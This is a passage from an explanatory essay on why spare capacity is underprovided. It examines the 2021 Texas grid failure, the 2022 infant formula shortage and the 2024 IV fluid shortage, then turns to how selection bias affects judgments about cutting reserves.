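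The once-in-ten-years standard is strict. *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur, 2023) cites a calculation that, at a capacity cost of $80,000 per megawatt a year, the standard makes sense only if customers value lost power at $267,000 per megawatt-hour. That is more than 1,000 times the average retail price, and would make an hour of a home's central air conditioning worth over $1,000. The figure implies about 0.3 hours of shortage a year (80,000 ÷ 267,000), or three hours a decade. If planners allowed 24 hours of shortage a decade, the implied value would fall to about $33,000 per megawatt-hour.

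A single value of lost load is crude because it doesn't account for the weather, the length of the outage or whether customers had warning. An hour without power on a mild evening counts the same as an hour on the third day of a freeze.

### How high prices are meant to pay for reserve plants

Texas has an energy-only market, so no regulator requires a reserve margin and plants earn money only by selling power. The most expensive plant needed at any moment sets the price for all of them. When power is scarce, the price can climb to a legal cap, which was $9,000 per megawatt-hour in February 2021. The price averaged about $28 between 2013 and 2020, so a plant could earn more from one hour at the cap than from 300 hours at the average price.

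Suppose a reserve plant costs $100,000 per megawatt a year and earns money only when the price is at the cap. Ignoring fuel, it would need about 11 hours a year at a cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour to break even, or 20 hours at a cap of $5,000. If investors expect fewer hours than that, they do not build. The reserve then shrinks as demand grows, and hours of scarcity become more common until a new plant would be profitable.

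In theory, the market therefore settles at about 11 hours of top prices a year. Those hours need not involve blackouts, because ERCOT adds to the price as spare capacity runs low, before anyone loses power. But a plant isn't guaranteed those hours in any given year and may wait several years for them.

Price caps can also keep worthwhile plants from earning back their cost. Suppose customers value lost power at $20,000 per megawatt-hour, and a new one-megawatt plant would prevent five hours of shortage a year. The plant is worth $100,000 a year to them, which is also what it costs. If the price is capped at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the plant earns only $45,000 a year. Economists call the $55,000 shortfall "missing money".

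Regulators keep the caps partly because most households pay a fixed rate and don't use less when the wholesale price jumps. Without a cap, a large generator could hold back some of its output and charge almost anything for the rest. But according to *Electricity Market-Clearing With Extreme Events* (2024), caps can lead investors to value electricity less than they would in a market that fully priced the risk of disaster.

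High prices also do little to protect a careful buyer. During a shortage, the grid operator cuts off whole neighbourhoods, regardless of which retailers failed to buy enough power. Customers of a retailer that paid for plenty of reserve lose power along with everyone else, so each retailer has reason to leave the expense to the others, as with the ten towns sharing one standby unit.

### What happened in February 2021

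The main account is FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The cold reached Texas on 8 February. For a week, wind turbines froze and gas shortages shut some plants, but enough kept running to meet demand. Then an arctic front lowered the temperature in Austin to 6°F (−14°C). On the evening of 14 February, demand reached 69,871 megawatts, a winter record, while plants were failing quickly.

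A grid has to match supply and demand continuously. American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. If the Texas grid stays at or below 59.4 cycles for more than nine minutes, power plants may disconnect automatically, which makes the shortage worse. Shortly after midnight the frequency began to fall. Operators ordered the first blackouts at 1:20 a.m. and kept adding to them, but the frequency still stayed at or below 59.4 cycles for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for another five minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation could have disconnected and the whole grid could have blacked out.

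By 7 p.m. on 15 February, operators had cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand, and they kept ordering blackouts for nearly three days. From that morning until the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half the record winter peak demand, was unavailable. Some people had no power for four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. The causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

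### Why a 50% reserve margin was not enough

Planners had expected 82,284 megawatts of capacity and a peak demand of 54,935 megawatts, after subtracting the use that customers had agreed to cut in an emergency. That gave a reserve margin of 49.8%.

Planners badly underestimated demand. Even their forecast for an extreme winter, 67,200 megawatts, was too low by 14.3%. Without blackouts, demand would have peaked at about 77,000 megawatts. Texas has many poorly insulated homes with electric heating, and few recent winters had been cold enough to show how much power those homes would use. Measured against that peak, the margin was about 7%.

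That would still have been nearly enough if the plants had worked as well as they usually do. ERCOT normally assumed that about 8,600 megawatts would be out for repairs or maintenance in winter. With that much out, it would have been roughly 3,000 megawatts short, and customers who had agreed to cut their use could have covered most of the gap. The shortage became a disaster because many more plants failed than usual.

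Across Texas and the neighbouring states, freezing caused 44% of the plant failures and fuel problems caused 31%, mostly because gas did not arrive. Another 21% were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell. In 81% of the freezing failures, the air was warmer than the lowest temperature the plant's owner had said it could handle. Some owners had not accounted for wind, which strips heat from exposed pipes and boilers, and many in Texas did not know their plants' limits.

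The parts that froze were often small. FERC and NERC calculated that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades could have cut the capacity lost to freezing in Texas by 67%. This suggests that, for much of the reserve, insulation and heating cables mattered more than extra plants.

The gas system failed at the same time, and at the worst point Texas gas production was 70% below its January average. Wells and processing plants froze, producers shut some wells to protect them, and others lost electricity. Most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the list of sites protected from blackouts, so some of the blackouts that saved the grid also cut the fuel supply to its power plants. At least one gas producer had signed up to have its power cut in an emergency. Power losses, including those from fallen lines, caused only about a fifth of the drop in gas production, so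 protecting these sites would have helped but would not have prevented the shortage.

The gas plants were therefore exposed to a common-cause failure, and more plants drawing on the same frozen wells would have added little power. Owners could have bought firmer supplies. Only 45 of the 185 gas-fired units in Texas that had fuel trouble had firm contracts for both the gas and the pipeline space to deliver it. Owners had told the federal regulator in 2012 that their plants ran too seldom to justify the cost of firm pipeline contracts. An owner who avoids this part of a reserve plant's carrying cost has a cheaper plant that may not run in a freeze.

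Backup fuel did little better. Of the Texas units that had trouble during the freeze, 41 could burn a second fuel, usually oil. Fourteen tried to switch, and 12 of those either failed to switch or broke down afterwards. In one case, the problem was that the unit had never run on its backup fuel. In the neighbouring grid to the north, 37 of 38 units switched successfully, so backup fuel can work in a freeze.

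### The warning of 2011

In February 2011, a freeze knocked out 14,702 megawatts of generating capacity and led to blackouts in Texas and the Southwest. A federal investigation then recommended insulating and inspecting vulnerable equipment, training staff every year, designing new plants for the lowest temperature recorded nearby, and reviewing which gas facilities should be protected from blackouts. Failures on all these points contributed to the 2021 disaster.

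Owners asked who would pay. One commenter told the standard-setting body that another winter event of that size might not come for 30 years, and that winter protection would have to compete with other programmes for money. The question was fair, and the 2021 investigators accepted it by recommending that owners have a way to recover the cost.

After the 2011 freeze, ERCOT and regional inspectors visited 75 to 80 generating units a year, and losses from frozen instruments fell in later cold spells. But inspectors could check only whether an owner was following its winter plan. They found it hard to judge whether the plan would work until a freeze tested it. Milder cold spells may have made the grid look safer than it was.

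Texas had seen severe cold before. In 1989, Houston and Galveston had 14 days below freezing within two or three weeks, with lower temperatures than in 2021. Planners who looked only at recent winters missed freezes like these.

The Dallas analysts also made a much lower damage estimate of $4.3 billion, which counts only the value of the lost electricity. If such a freeze comes once in ten years, prevention is worth up to $430 million a year. Spread over the 34,000 megawatts that were unavailable, that is about $12,600 per megawatt a year, an eighth of the cost of the new reserve plant above. The estimate is probably far too low because it leaves out the deaths and most of the indirect damage, but even it shows that protecting existing plants could be worth a good deal of money.

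### Did the market discourage preparation?

A plant that kept running through about 70 hours at $9,000 per megawatt-hour earned roughly $630,000 per megawatt, more than six years of the reserve plant's cost. It is hard to see why owners would forgo that much money by not insulating their plants.

Mays, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Private risk and social resilience in liberalized electricity markets*, offer an explanation that assumes only that investors dislike risk and cannot trade all of it away. In an invented example, a plant costs $100,000 per megawatt a year and earns $1.1 million per megawatt in a freeze that has a 10% chance of coming each year. It profits by $10,000 per megawatt a year on average, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that no freeze comes in its first ten years. The owner would then have spent $1 million per megawatt and earned nothing, so a cautious investor may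 refuse to build the plant, or to spend money on winter protection with a similar payoff.

Electricity retailers face the opposite risk, because a freeze can force them to pay $9,000 per megawatt-hour for power they have promised customers at a low fixed price. Both the retailer and the plant would be safer if the retailer paid the plant a fixed annual fee in return for power at a normal price. If contracts like this were easy to buy and sell, the plant would get built.

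In practice this trade falls short. Power for one place and hour is a poor substitute for power at another, so long-term contracts are hard to resell. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a retailer can skip the insurance, keep the profit in ordinary years and go bankrupt if prices soar. After the freeze, many retailers, municipal utilities and cooperatives were bankrupt or close to it, according to Energy Innovation's *Lessons from the Texas Big Freeze*. Households bear much of the harm from a blackout but have no say in the contracts between plants and retailers.

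Mays and colleagues suggest requiring retailers either to sign long-term contracts or to compensate customers for power they do not receive. Mays (2022) warns in a set of slides that contracts transfer risk to the supply side rather than removing it. A plant that has promised power and then freezes has to buy it at the scarcity price, which could ruin the owner.

Whether the $9,000 price cap was too low depends on which estimate of the damage is right. The Dallas analysts assumed blackouts averaging 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or about 987,000 megawatt-hours. The $4.3 billion estimate works out to about $4,400 per megawatt-hour, which is below the cap, so plant owners would already have had enough reason to prepare. The $80 billion to $130 billion estimate works out to $81,000 to $132,000 per megawatt-hour, so owners would have been paid at most about a ninth of what their power was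 worth. The higher range includes some damage that extra power would not have prevented, so the true value probably lies between the two.

Comparing Texas with its neighbours is a rough test of whether its market was the problem. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, and MISO South, which covers Louisiana and nearby areas, both require electricity suppliers to arrange enough capacity in advance. Power plants in both regions failed on a similar scale to those in Texas.

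| | Texas (ERCOT) | Southwest Power Pool | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve margin expected that winter | 49.8% | 59.1% | 48.8% (all of MISO) |
| Average capacity unavailable at the worst time | 34,000 MW | 20,000 MW | 14,500 MW |
| As a share of the expected winter peak | 59% | 48% | 51% |
| Largest blackout ordered for lack of power | 20,000 MW | 2,718 MW | 700 MW |

Neighbouring grids had much smaller blackouts than Texas mainly because they could import nearly 13,000 megawatts from grids further east, where the weather was milder. Texas could import only a little over 1,000 megawatts. Plants in a different climate served as a reserve when local ones had frozen. The Southwest Power Pool, one of the neighbouring grids, had smaller blackouts even though 15% of its generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7% in Texas.

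The comparison makes the energy-only market an unlikely explanation for most of the frozen equipment. It does not refute the argument from risk, which is about preparing for disasters and could apply to plants paid in other ways.

### The case for the Texas market

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who co-wrote the paper with Mays, defends the Texas market in *The State Senate is Messing with Texas* (Knowledge Problem, 2023). She argues that Texas had enough capacity in 2021, if it had performed as forecast. High prices had attracted large amounts of gas, wind and solar generation, and the grid had come through several hot summers without widespread outages. In her view, lawmakers who subsidise more gas plants would pay for capacity that mostly sits idle and depends on the same vulnerable gas supply. She thinks protecting gas wells and processing plants would be cheaper and more effective.

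The federal evidence doesn't support Kiesling's claim that the gas system was the main cause. Across the region, freezing inside power plants caused more failures than gas shortages did. Her claim about capacity also depends on plants working nearly perfectly, because ordinary winter breakdowns would have left Texas slightly short. She is right, though, that building more of the same plants does little to prevent freezing or gas shortages.

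She still agrees with her co-authors that the market leads to too little investment in resilience, and she wants gas contracts that buyers can enforce. Both sides accept that better contracts are needed, but whether companies will sign them voluntarily is an open question. Mays doubts that a grid can rely entirely on voluntary contracts.

### Does a capacity market buy a reserve that works?

A capacity market addresses missing money directly. The grid operator forecasts how much capacity it will need, certifies how much each plant can provide and pays for it in advance, usually through an auction. This gives investors a steadier income than rare price spikes do. But companies have also built a lot of new capacity in energy-only markets and under the older system, in which a regulated monopoly recovers its costs from customers. Monopolies tend to build too much under that system because they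 are almost sure to get their money back.

Capacity prices can also change a lot from one auction to the next. PJM's auction for the year starting June 2024 set a price of about $29 per megawatt a day, or $10,600 a year, which is a tenth of the cost of the reserve plant in the example. The next auction set a price of about $270 a day, or $98,500 a year. PJM pays only for the capacity it credits. At a credit of two thirds, a simple gas turbine would get about $66,000 a year at the higher price for each megawatt of its rated size, and would have to cover the rest of its cost by selling power.

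Making sure that the plants work is harder. California had a capacity requirement when it ran short of power during a heat wave in August 2020. The rules focused on the hour of highest demand, and credited solar farms with more than 3,000 megawatts of capacity. Demand stayed high into the evening, but solar output fell from 3,460 megawatts at 6:30 p.m. to 195 megawatts by 7:30 p.m., and the state ordered blackouts.

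Capacity market rules traditionally excused gas shortages as outside a plant's control and set only modest penalties for other failures. A plant could fail during the one week it was most needed and still keep most of its annual payment. PJM and New England now charge plants thousands of dollars for each megawatt-hour they fail to deliver in an emergency, which brings the incentive closer to that of an energy-only market.

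Even so, some plants that had sold their capacity failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Gas shortfalls at some plants led PJM and New England to apply penalties for only the second time in more than five years. Critics fear that tougher penalties will deter investors or raise capacity prices.

Borenstein and colleagues doubt that a typical capacity market would have coped much better with the Texas freeze. Plants already stood to earn $9,000 for every megawatt-hour they produced, arguably a stronger incentive than any capacity market offered, and almost half of them still failed. A payment can get a plant built, but the plant also needs insulation and fuel to run in a freeze. The grid operator has to check these before the emergency, because a penalty afterward comes too late to help customers.

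Shu and Mays (2022) think in *Beyond capacity* that regulators have relied too much on one kind of contract, and that an efficient market would have many kinds to suit buyers and sellers who face different risks. A variety of contracts may be better in principle, but a regulator can check one standard contract more easily than dozens of private ones.

### What Texas has changed since

Texas now requires power plants to prepare for winter and has them inspected. From April 2023, federal standards also required owners to have a cold-weather plan and maintain their protection against freezing. Investigators pointed out that the new standard did not require any specific protection, and asked for rules that would make owners identify and protect the parts most likely to freeze. These winter rules address the largest cause of the 2021 failures, though they add no capacity.

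Texas also decided to fund new gas plants. The 2023 proposal that Kiesling criticised would have made customers pay for 10,000 megawatts of gas plants, with a guaranteed profit of 10%. The state instead chose to lend money to companies that build them, which costs the public less if the companies repay the loans. The loans make plants cheaper to build, but the plants still have to cover their costs by selling power, and the loans do not ensure that they have fuel in a freeze.

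Regulators considered going further with performance credits. Plants would have earned credits for being available in the hours when the grid was tightest, and retailers would have had to buy them. The scheme would have brought Texas closer to a capacity market, with payment tied to performance, but regulators shelved it in December 2024.

Texas also has a new reliability standard, with a first assessment in 2026. It covers how long blackouts last and how much demand they cut off, as well as how often they may occur. The old standard would count a one-hour shortage and the three days of February 2021 as one event each, so the new one better reflects what people want from a reserve. The assessment will still depend on what planners assume about frozen plants and gas shortages.

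Growing demand from data centres makes the assessment harder. If 10,000 megawatts of new demand had joined the grid before the winter of 2020/21 with no new plants, the expected reserve margin would have fallen from 49.8% to about 27%. That is still nearly twice the reference level, so the grid would have looked safe. Some data centres could agree to switch off in an emergency, which would add to the reserve without new plants. But customers' promises to cut their use need testing as much as power plants do, as shown by the gas producer that signed up to have its power cut in an emergency.

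## How did infant formula and sterile drugs come to depend on single factories?

A grid operator can inspect a power plant before winter, but a hospital has little idea how well the maker of its intravenous (IV) fluids would cope with a flood, and parents know even less about the factory that makes their infant formula. In February 2022, the closure of one factory in Michigan left much of the United States short of formula. In September 2024, a hurricane flooded a factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the country's IV fluids.

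### One large factory is cheaper than two

A sterile factory needs clean rooms, constant testing and staff trained to keep bacteria out, and most of this costs the same whether the factory is busy or not. The product can be very cheap. Hospitals pay about $2 a litre for basic IV fluid, according to *A Systems-based Emergency Department Intervention to Conserve Intravenous Fluids*.

Suppose a factory costs $100 million a year to run, however little it makes, plus 80 cents for each litre. If it makes 100 million litres a year, each litre costs $1.80. If two such factories split that output equally, each litre costs $2.80. At a price of $2 a litre, one factory earns a modest profit, but two both lose money.

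The same pressure applies within a company. Abbott, one of the largest American formula makers, produced all of its metabolic formula, for babies who cannot properly digest ordinary milk proteins, at its factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Other factories cannot always fill in, because a line that makes powdered formula cannot switch to liquid.

### Why a spare line does not pay

Suppose the owner of the IV factory could keep an idle line at another site for $4 million a year. Once in 20 years, the main factory closes for six months, and the idle line could make 10 million litres in that time. The maker would earn $1.20 per litre above production costs, or $12 million in total. That averages $0.6 million a year over the 20 years, so the idle line would lose the maker $3.4 million a year.

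But if a litre is worth $20 to a hospital that would otherwise postpone an operation, the 10 million litres are worth $180 million more to hospitals than their price. That averages $9 million a year, or 9 cents for each litre the maker normally sells. Recovering the maker's loss would add only 3.4 cents to the price of each of those litres, so hospitals should be glad to pay the increase.

Buyers cannot see the reliability they are paying for. A rival with no spare line can promise the same reliability and charge 3.4 cents less, and for years nothing will happen to show the difference. If buyers choose on price, the rival wins the contract, and the maker with the spare line drops it or loses its customers.

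Higher prices in a shortage could also pay for the idle line, as they are meant to for reserve plants in Texas. In this example the price would have to reach $8.80 a litre, more than four times the usual price, and a fixed-price supply contract would rule that out.

Even a buyer who could tell which suppliers were reliable might not benefit from paying for that reliability. After the 2024 hurricane, the maker, Baxter, rationed its fluids by each hospital's past orders and medical need, according to *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*. Paying a little extra for safer supply would not have increased a hospital's share.

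In August 2024, two and a half years after its recall, Abbott still held the government formula contracts in 36 states. Some of those contracts had probably not yet come up for renewal, so this is only partial evidence of how many customers a maker loses when its factory fails. A maker that risked losing its customers for good would have a much stronger reason to prepare, but Abbott's losses were hardly large enough to push other makers into building spare lines.

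Factories are hard to judge even for inspectors. In September 2021, a former employee at Sturgis alleged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates formula and drugs, that the plant had falsified testing records and hidden information during a 2019 audit. If an inspector on site can miss such things, a buyer comparing prices is even less likely to notice them.

### One brand of formula in each state

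Federal bidding rules are another source of concentration in the formula market. More than half of the infant formula Americans use goes to families in WIC, a federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children. Since 1989, federal law has generally required each state to choose one supplier by competitive bidding, as GAO's *WIC Infant Formula* (2025) explains. Some states bid together.

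Mothers collect the formula free at a shop, the state pays the shop the retail price, and the maker sends the state a rebate for each tin. The contract goes to the maker with the lowest price after the rebate, and contracts last 4.7 years on average.

In contracts that began in 2020, the average rebate on ordinary powdered formula was 124% of the wholesale price. A maker that sells a tin to shops for $10 would pay the state $12.40, a loss of $2.40 before production costs.

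Makers accept this because the contract brings in other customers. Shops give the winning brand more shelf space, and doctors often recommend it to everyone so they don't have to ask who is in WIC. GAO estimated that winning a contract raises a brand's share of a state's market by 58 percentage points. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition regulator, reported that contract holders have 84% of their state's market on average. Agri-Pulse, a farm news outlet, notes that this figure covers 30 states and comes from a 2011 analysis by the Department of Agriculture.

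Small makers can hardly compete. A bidder has to supply a whole state or group of states with powder, liquid concentrate and ready-to-feed formula and match rebates that only a company with large sales elsewhere can afford. By August 2024, Abbott and Mead Johnson held nearly all the contracts.

It is less clear that WIC caused the concentration of the whole industry. The Cato Institute quotes the FTC as saying that the contracts might contribute to it. *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024), by the National Academies, a body that advises the US government on science, concludes that WIC's bidding is not the driver. The two largest suppliers had 66% of the national market in 2022, less than in the 1980s and similar to other rich countries. The National Academies' conclusion is more convincing, since bidding became mandatory only in 1989.

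They also argue that shortage risk should be measured by how much of the country's production is in one building, not by sales. If one factory made ten brands, a shutdown there would cut off the supply of all ten.

### The shortage of 2022

Several babies had fallen ill, and at least two had died, from infections with a type of bacteria that inspectors also found at Sturgis. On 17 February 2022, Abbott recalled powdered formula made there, and it stopped production at the plant. The plant reopened after about four months, but then a flood closed it again. The FDA asked shops to limit customers to five tins each.

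The shortage peaked that summer. According to the National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024), between 18% and 70% of formula products were out of stock, and the rate exceeded 90% in several states, many of which had Abbott contracts. These rates overstate the problem somewhat, because they count a missing product even if a good substitute was in stock. But Census Bureau estimates suggest that more than a third of parents with infants were affected, and 81% of parents in a small survey had to change brand or type.

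States with other suppliers ran short too, partly because of the rebates. A rival such as Mead Johnson made almost no money, or lost money, on formula it sold through WIC in its own states. In states that Abbott supplied, it received the full wholesale price while Abbott paid the state's rebate. Rivals therefore had reason to send formula to the states where Abbott's was missing, which helped those states but spread the shortage. Families also stocked up, and in the small survey a fifth of households had at least four weeks' supply at home.

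Getting formula to WIC families required changing rules as well as finding supplies. A WIC card normally works only for certain sizes of the contract brand. The Department of Agriculture began waiving these rules within days, but it had the power to do so only because national disaster declarations for Covid-19 were still in force. In nine states, a mother who found another brand in a shop could not buy it with her WIC card until she had the card updated at a clinic.

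Officials also did not know where the formula was. Makers reported what they produced, but nobody could track it through distributors, so some states sent staff to look at the shelves.

Supply recovered as other makers raised output and Abbott flew formula in from its factory in Ireland. The FDA allowed some foreign formula that did not meet every American requirement, and the White House paid for flights to bring it in. Total imports rose from roughly 900 tonnes a month at the end of 2021 to a peak of about 3,000. The last WIC waivers ran until June 2023.

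### Do the rebates justify the risk?

The rebates saved $1.6 billion in 2023, which paid for the benefits of 1.3 million people a month, or about one in five WIC participants. Mississippi used to buy formula at a fixed price and hand it out itself. It paid $8.6 million a year for powdered formula under its 2017 contract, and GAO estimated that a rebate contract would have cost about $1 million.

The contracts also raise the winning brand's retail price by about 1.7%, or 30 cents on a typical tin. Families outside WIC pay this increase every year.

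If states each contracted with two makers and lost a quarter of their rebates as a result, the change would cost $400 million a year, enough to support about 325,000 participants. If a shortage like the one in 2022 comes once in 20 years, the change would be worth making only if it avoided at least $8 billion of harm each time. The harm in 2022 included sick babies, unpaid household bills and months of anxiety, so a large figure is not absurd.

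But a second brand in each state would not have avoided most of it, because the Sturgis closure cut the country's supply by the same amount whichever brand each state had chosen. A second supplier would already have had products on the shelves and deliveries running, which would have made the shortage easier to manage but would not have increased the supply. The loss of rebates could also be much more than a quarter. With only two makers bidding, a rule that two must win would guarantee both a contract, and neither would have much reason to offer a discount.

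The case for keeping the rebates and spending on production instead looks stronger. The National Academies recommend tax credits for makers that modernise their factories, including by adding barriers that stop contamination spreading between areas, so that a problem in one room need not close the whole plant. This could work even where the market will not support a second factory.

Rebates fell to 90% of the wholesale price in contracts that began in 2023, as the number of formula-fed babies declined. The saving that justifies the system may therefore be smaller in future.

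### The flood at North Cove

Hurricane Helene struck Baxter's North Cove plant, near Marion, North Carolina, on 27 September 2024. In one survey, 54% of health care providers had ten days' supply of IV fluids or less, and 17% were starting to cancel planned procedures.

| Date | What had recovered |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Two production lines, with about half of the plant's earlier capacity |
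| 13 January 2025 | Nine of ten lines, with more than 85% of capacity |
| 22 January 2025 | Full allocations to customers for two saline products |
| 8 August 2025 | FDA declared the shortage of ordinary saline over |

The November figures come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter releases first batch of 1-liter IV solutions post-hurricane*, and the January capacity from Baxter's *U.S. IV Products* (2025), a letter telling customers that the company expected to return to full output early that year. So Baxter rebuilt most of its capacity in under four months, but the official shortage lasted more than ten. Bettelheim's *FDA says IV fluid shortage from hurricane is over* (2025) reported that some other injectable solutions were still short when the shortage ended.

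### How much fluid hospitals could do without

Hospitals in one health system turned out to need much less IV fluid than they had been using. Nahass, Parikh and colleagues studied the system, which monitored its use in real time and changed the ordering prompts in its electronic records. IVTEAM's *How to manage an intravenous fluid shortage crisis* reports that use fell by as much as 44%. Across 68,430 patient encounters, there was no significant change in deaths or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that too little fluid can cause.

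The emergency department that paid $2 a litre cut its daily use from 56.3 litres to 24.8, although it saw about as many patients as before. This saved $63 a day, too little for any manager to reorganise a department in an ordinary year. The low price that discouraged makers from keeping spare lines had therefore also let hospitals grow wasteful, which left them with waste they could cut in a shortage.

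Suppose the country normally uses 100 units of fluid, and the flood takes away 60. If hospitals change nothing, they are 60 units short. If they all cut their use by 44%, they need 56 units and have 40, so they are 16 short. Cutting back would cover almost three quarters of the loss, but 44% was one system's best result, and most hospitals probably did worse.

Some patients could not manage with less fluid. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found higher rates of kidney injury after surgery during the shortage, according to Anesthesiology News. This is consistent with the study by Nahass and colleagues, because an average over all patients can hide harm to a small group. *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use in critically ill children* reports that conservation rules did not reduce use in children's intensive care. Children's emergency departments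 did use less, with no rise in return visits that led to admission, according to Lurie Children's *Researchers evaluate intravenous fluid use in emergency departments following Hurricane Helene*. Fluid seems to have been easiest to save among patients who were well enough to drink.

Wasteful use of IV fluid provides slack because hospitals can cut it during a shortage. KFF Health News' *Nationwide IV Fluid Shortage Could Change How Hospitals Manage Patient Hydration* reported that some hospital administrators were rethinking routine IV hydration altogether. If hospitals make their savings permanent and manufacturers reduce capacity to match, the next flood will remove the same share of supply, and hospitals will have less waste to cut. Shorter hospital stays removed slack from hospital beds in much the same way.

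### Why the 2017 hurricane changed so little

Helene was the second hurricane in seven years to cause a shortage of medical products. In 2017, Hurricane Maria damaged about 100 drug and medical device makers in Puerto Rico. According to *FDA says IV saline shortage is over* (2025), saline had officially been in shortage in the United States since 2018, more than six years before Helene flooded North Cove. The date suggests a link with Maria but does not prove one.

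The warning was long enough to find another supplier, but none was found, probably because the economics had not changed. A litre of fluid was still too cheap to pay for an idle production line, and hospitals still could not tell which makers had one. A mild shortage that lasts for years may even weaken the pressure to fix it, because hospitals learn to manage and stop treating it as an emergency. Maria also did not show that North Cove was vulnerable, since the damage was elsewhere. This explanation is an inference, and there may have been efforts after 2017 that failed for other reasons.

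The recovery from Hurricane Helene fits this pattern. Baxter restored the same plant, and in August 2025 the American Hospital Association's *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage* still put the company's share of the country's IV solutions at 60%.

### Remedies since the shortages

A 2022 law requires formula makers to keep a "redundancy risk management plan" for each factory. The plan may propose other production sites, other suppliers or larger stocks, but the law does not require makers to pay for them. When the National Academies reviewed the requirement in 2024, the FDA had set no standard for a good plan and had no process for reviewing plans. A separate requirement to send the FDA a recovery plan after a recall was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

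WIC contracts changed more. After a recall, a maker must now pay rebates on its rivals' formula, as Abbott did voluntarily in 2022, and WIC families can buy other brands without a doctor's note. This makes a recall more expensive for the maker, so it should encourage some care. The requirement applies only to recalls, so a hurricane would not trigger it. One maker told GAO that it factors this risk into its bids, so states may pay for the protection through smaller rebates.

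Loosening import rules has helped in emergencies but does little between them. HealthDay's *FDA announces resolution of IV saline solutions shortage* reports that after Hurricane Helene, the FDA allowed temporary imports of IV fluids, reviewed manufacturing changes faster and extended expiry dates. During the formula shortage, the agency let in 22 ordinary formulas from eight companies and gave the companies until October 2025 to meet all American requirements. A foreign maker has little reason to reserve capacity for a market that opens only during shortages. Congress also suspended tariffs on formula for several months, but imports from Ireland, which had faced the full tariff, were already rising before that. The National Academies think regulation was a bigger barrier than tariffs.

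Reserves of ingredients would do little for saline, since salt and water did not run out after Helene. They could matter more for formula, whose makers share suppliers. In July 2026 the FDA wrote to the industry about two outbreaks of infant botulism, a rare form of paralysis, which it had traced to one contaminated dairy ingredient in two different formulas. National Law Review's *FDA Calls On Infant Formula Industry to Safeguard Against Contaminants* (2026) summarises the letter, which asked makers to audit their suppliers. Having two brands did not protect parents from this common-cause failure, and a reserve of the same ingredient would have been contaminated too. That October the FDA proposed its largest revision of formula standards in nearly 30 years, but Gounder points out in *The FDA answered a botulism outbreak with a vitamin rule* (2026) that it still does not require makers to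 test for the bacteria.

Paying makers or hospitals to hold a buffer of finished products avoids the main difficulty, that buyers cannot measure reliability, because they can count the stock. But the size of the buffer matters. During the formula shortage, one large hospital chain built up about six months' supply of some products and later found that this was far more than it needed, and expensive and disruptive to keep. For IV fluids, North Cove took 55 days to regain half its capacity. Replacing the missing 60% over that period would have required a buffer of 33 days' ordinary supply if hospitals had used fluid normally, or about nine days' if they had all cut their use by 44%.

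## Do these cases show a general pattern, or only the failures?

Shortages of masks, infant formula and IV fluid led to audits, inquiries and studies. Governments don't hold inquiries into reserves they cut and never needed, so the well-known failures may give a misleading picture of how often governments cut reserves and how much harm the cuts usually do.

Suppose a country has 1,000 reserves and cuts 200 of them. Over the next ten years, one in ten of the cut reserves and one in ten of the intact ones face a crisis. All 20 cut reserves that face one fail, as do eight of the 80 intact ones. If every failure leads to an inquiry, 20 of the 28 inquiries (71%) will find an earlier cut. The country kept 80% of its reserves, and 180 of its 200 cuts did no harm in those ten years, but someone who read only the inquiries could easily conclude that governments usually cut their reserves.

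Several of the best-known failures did not involve a cut in calm years. Texas expected a reserve margin of nearly 50% in the winter its grid failed. The makers of IV fluid and infant formula had little spare capacity to begin with. England's hospitals closed beds largely because patients were going home sooner. The clearest examples of governments building a reserve and then letting it go are the American and French mask stockpiles, California's mobile hospitals and Sweden's civil defence. These four examples show that this happens and how, but we can't tell from them how often it happens.

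### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a list of reserves made before anyone knew which ones would fall short in a crisis. Researchers would record the size of each reserve every year, in many places, whether or not a crisis came. They would have to count usable stock as well as money, because a budget can hold steady while masks expire. They would also have to compare reserves with other spending, because a government short of money also cuts other services, such as libraries.

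Healy and Malhotra's data on American counties come closest to answering this question, because they include places that had no disaster, but they give only weak support for a decline. Preparedness spending did not clearly fall over the period, because its direction after 2000 depends on whether one counts firefighting grants. And the data cover flood works and training, not the contents of warehouses.

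### Reserves that governments kept

The American stockpile that ran out of masks was still buying smallpox vaccine and anthrax drugs in late 2019, so calm years do not shrink every reserve. Duplication in ordinary government programmes can also grow without a crisis. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, counted more than 100 American federal programmes for surface transport, 82 for teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. He blames the committee system in Congress, where several committees have power over the same subject and each can create its own programme to send benefits to its members' constituents. Doran thinks some of this duplication is useful, because rival committees produce more information. One remedy he considers is an outside body like the one Congress used to close unneeded military bases. The use of such a body suggests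 that unneeded sites can survive for a long time when people work there.

Governments have also kept reserves and then thrown them away. In France, most of the FFP2 masks that the state handed out in 2009 came back unused. This does not show that the purchase was a mistake, because a reserve against a rare event will usually go to waste even when it is worth having. At the 10% chance of use estimated for French masks, for example, nine batches in ten would expire without a pandemic. But a fair count has to include the cost of that waste as well as the harm done by shortages.

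### Does duplication make a service more reliable?

Some cuts may do no harm because the spare unit added little safety. In the research behind his book *Parallel Systems*, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor tested this on public transport. *Redundancy in Public Transit* compares three American cities or regions.

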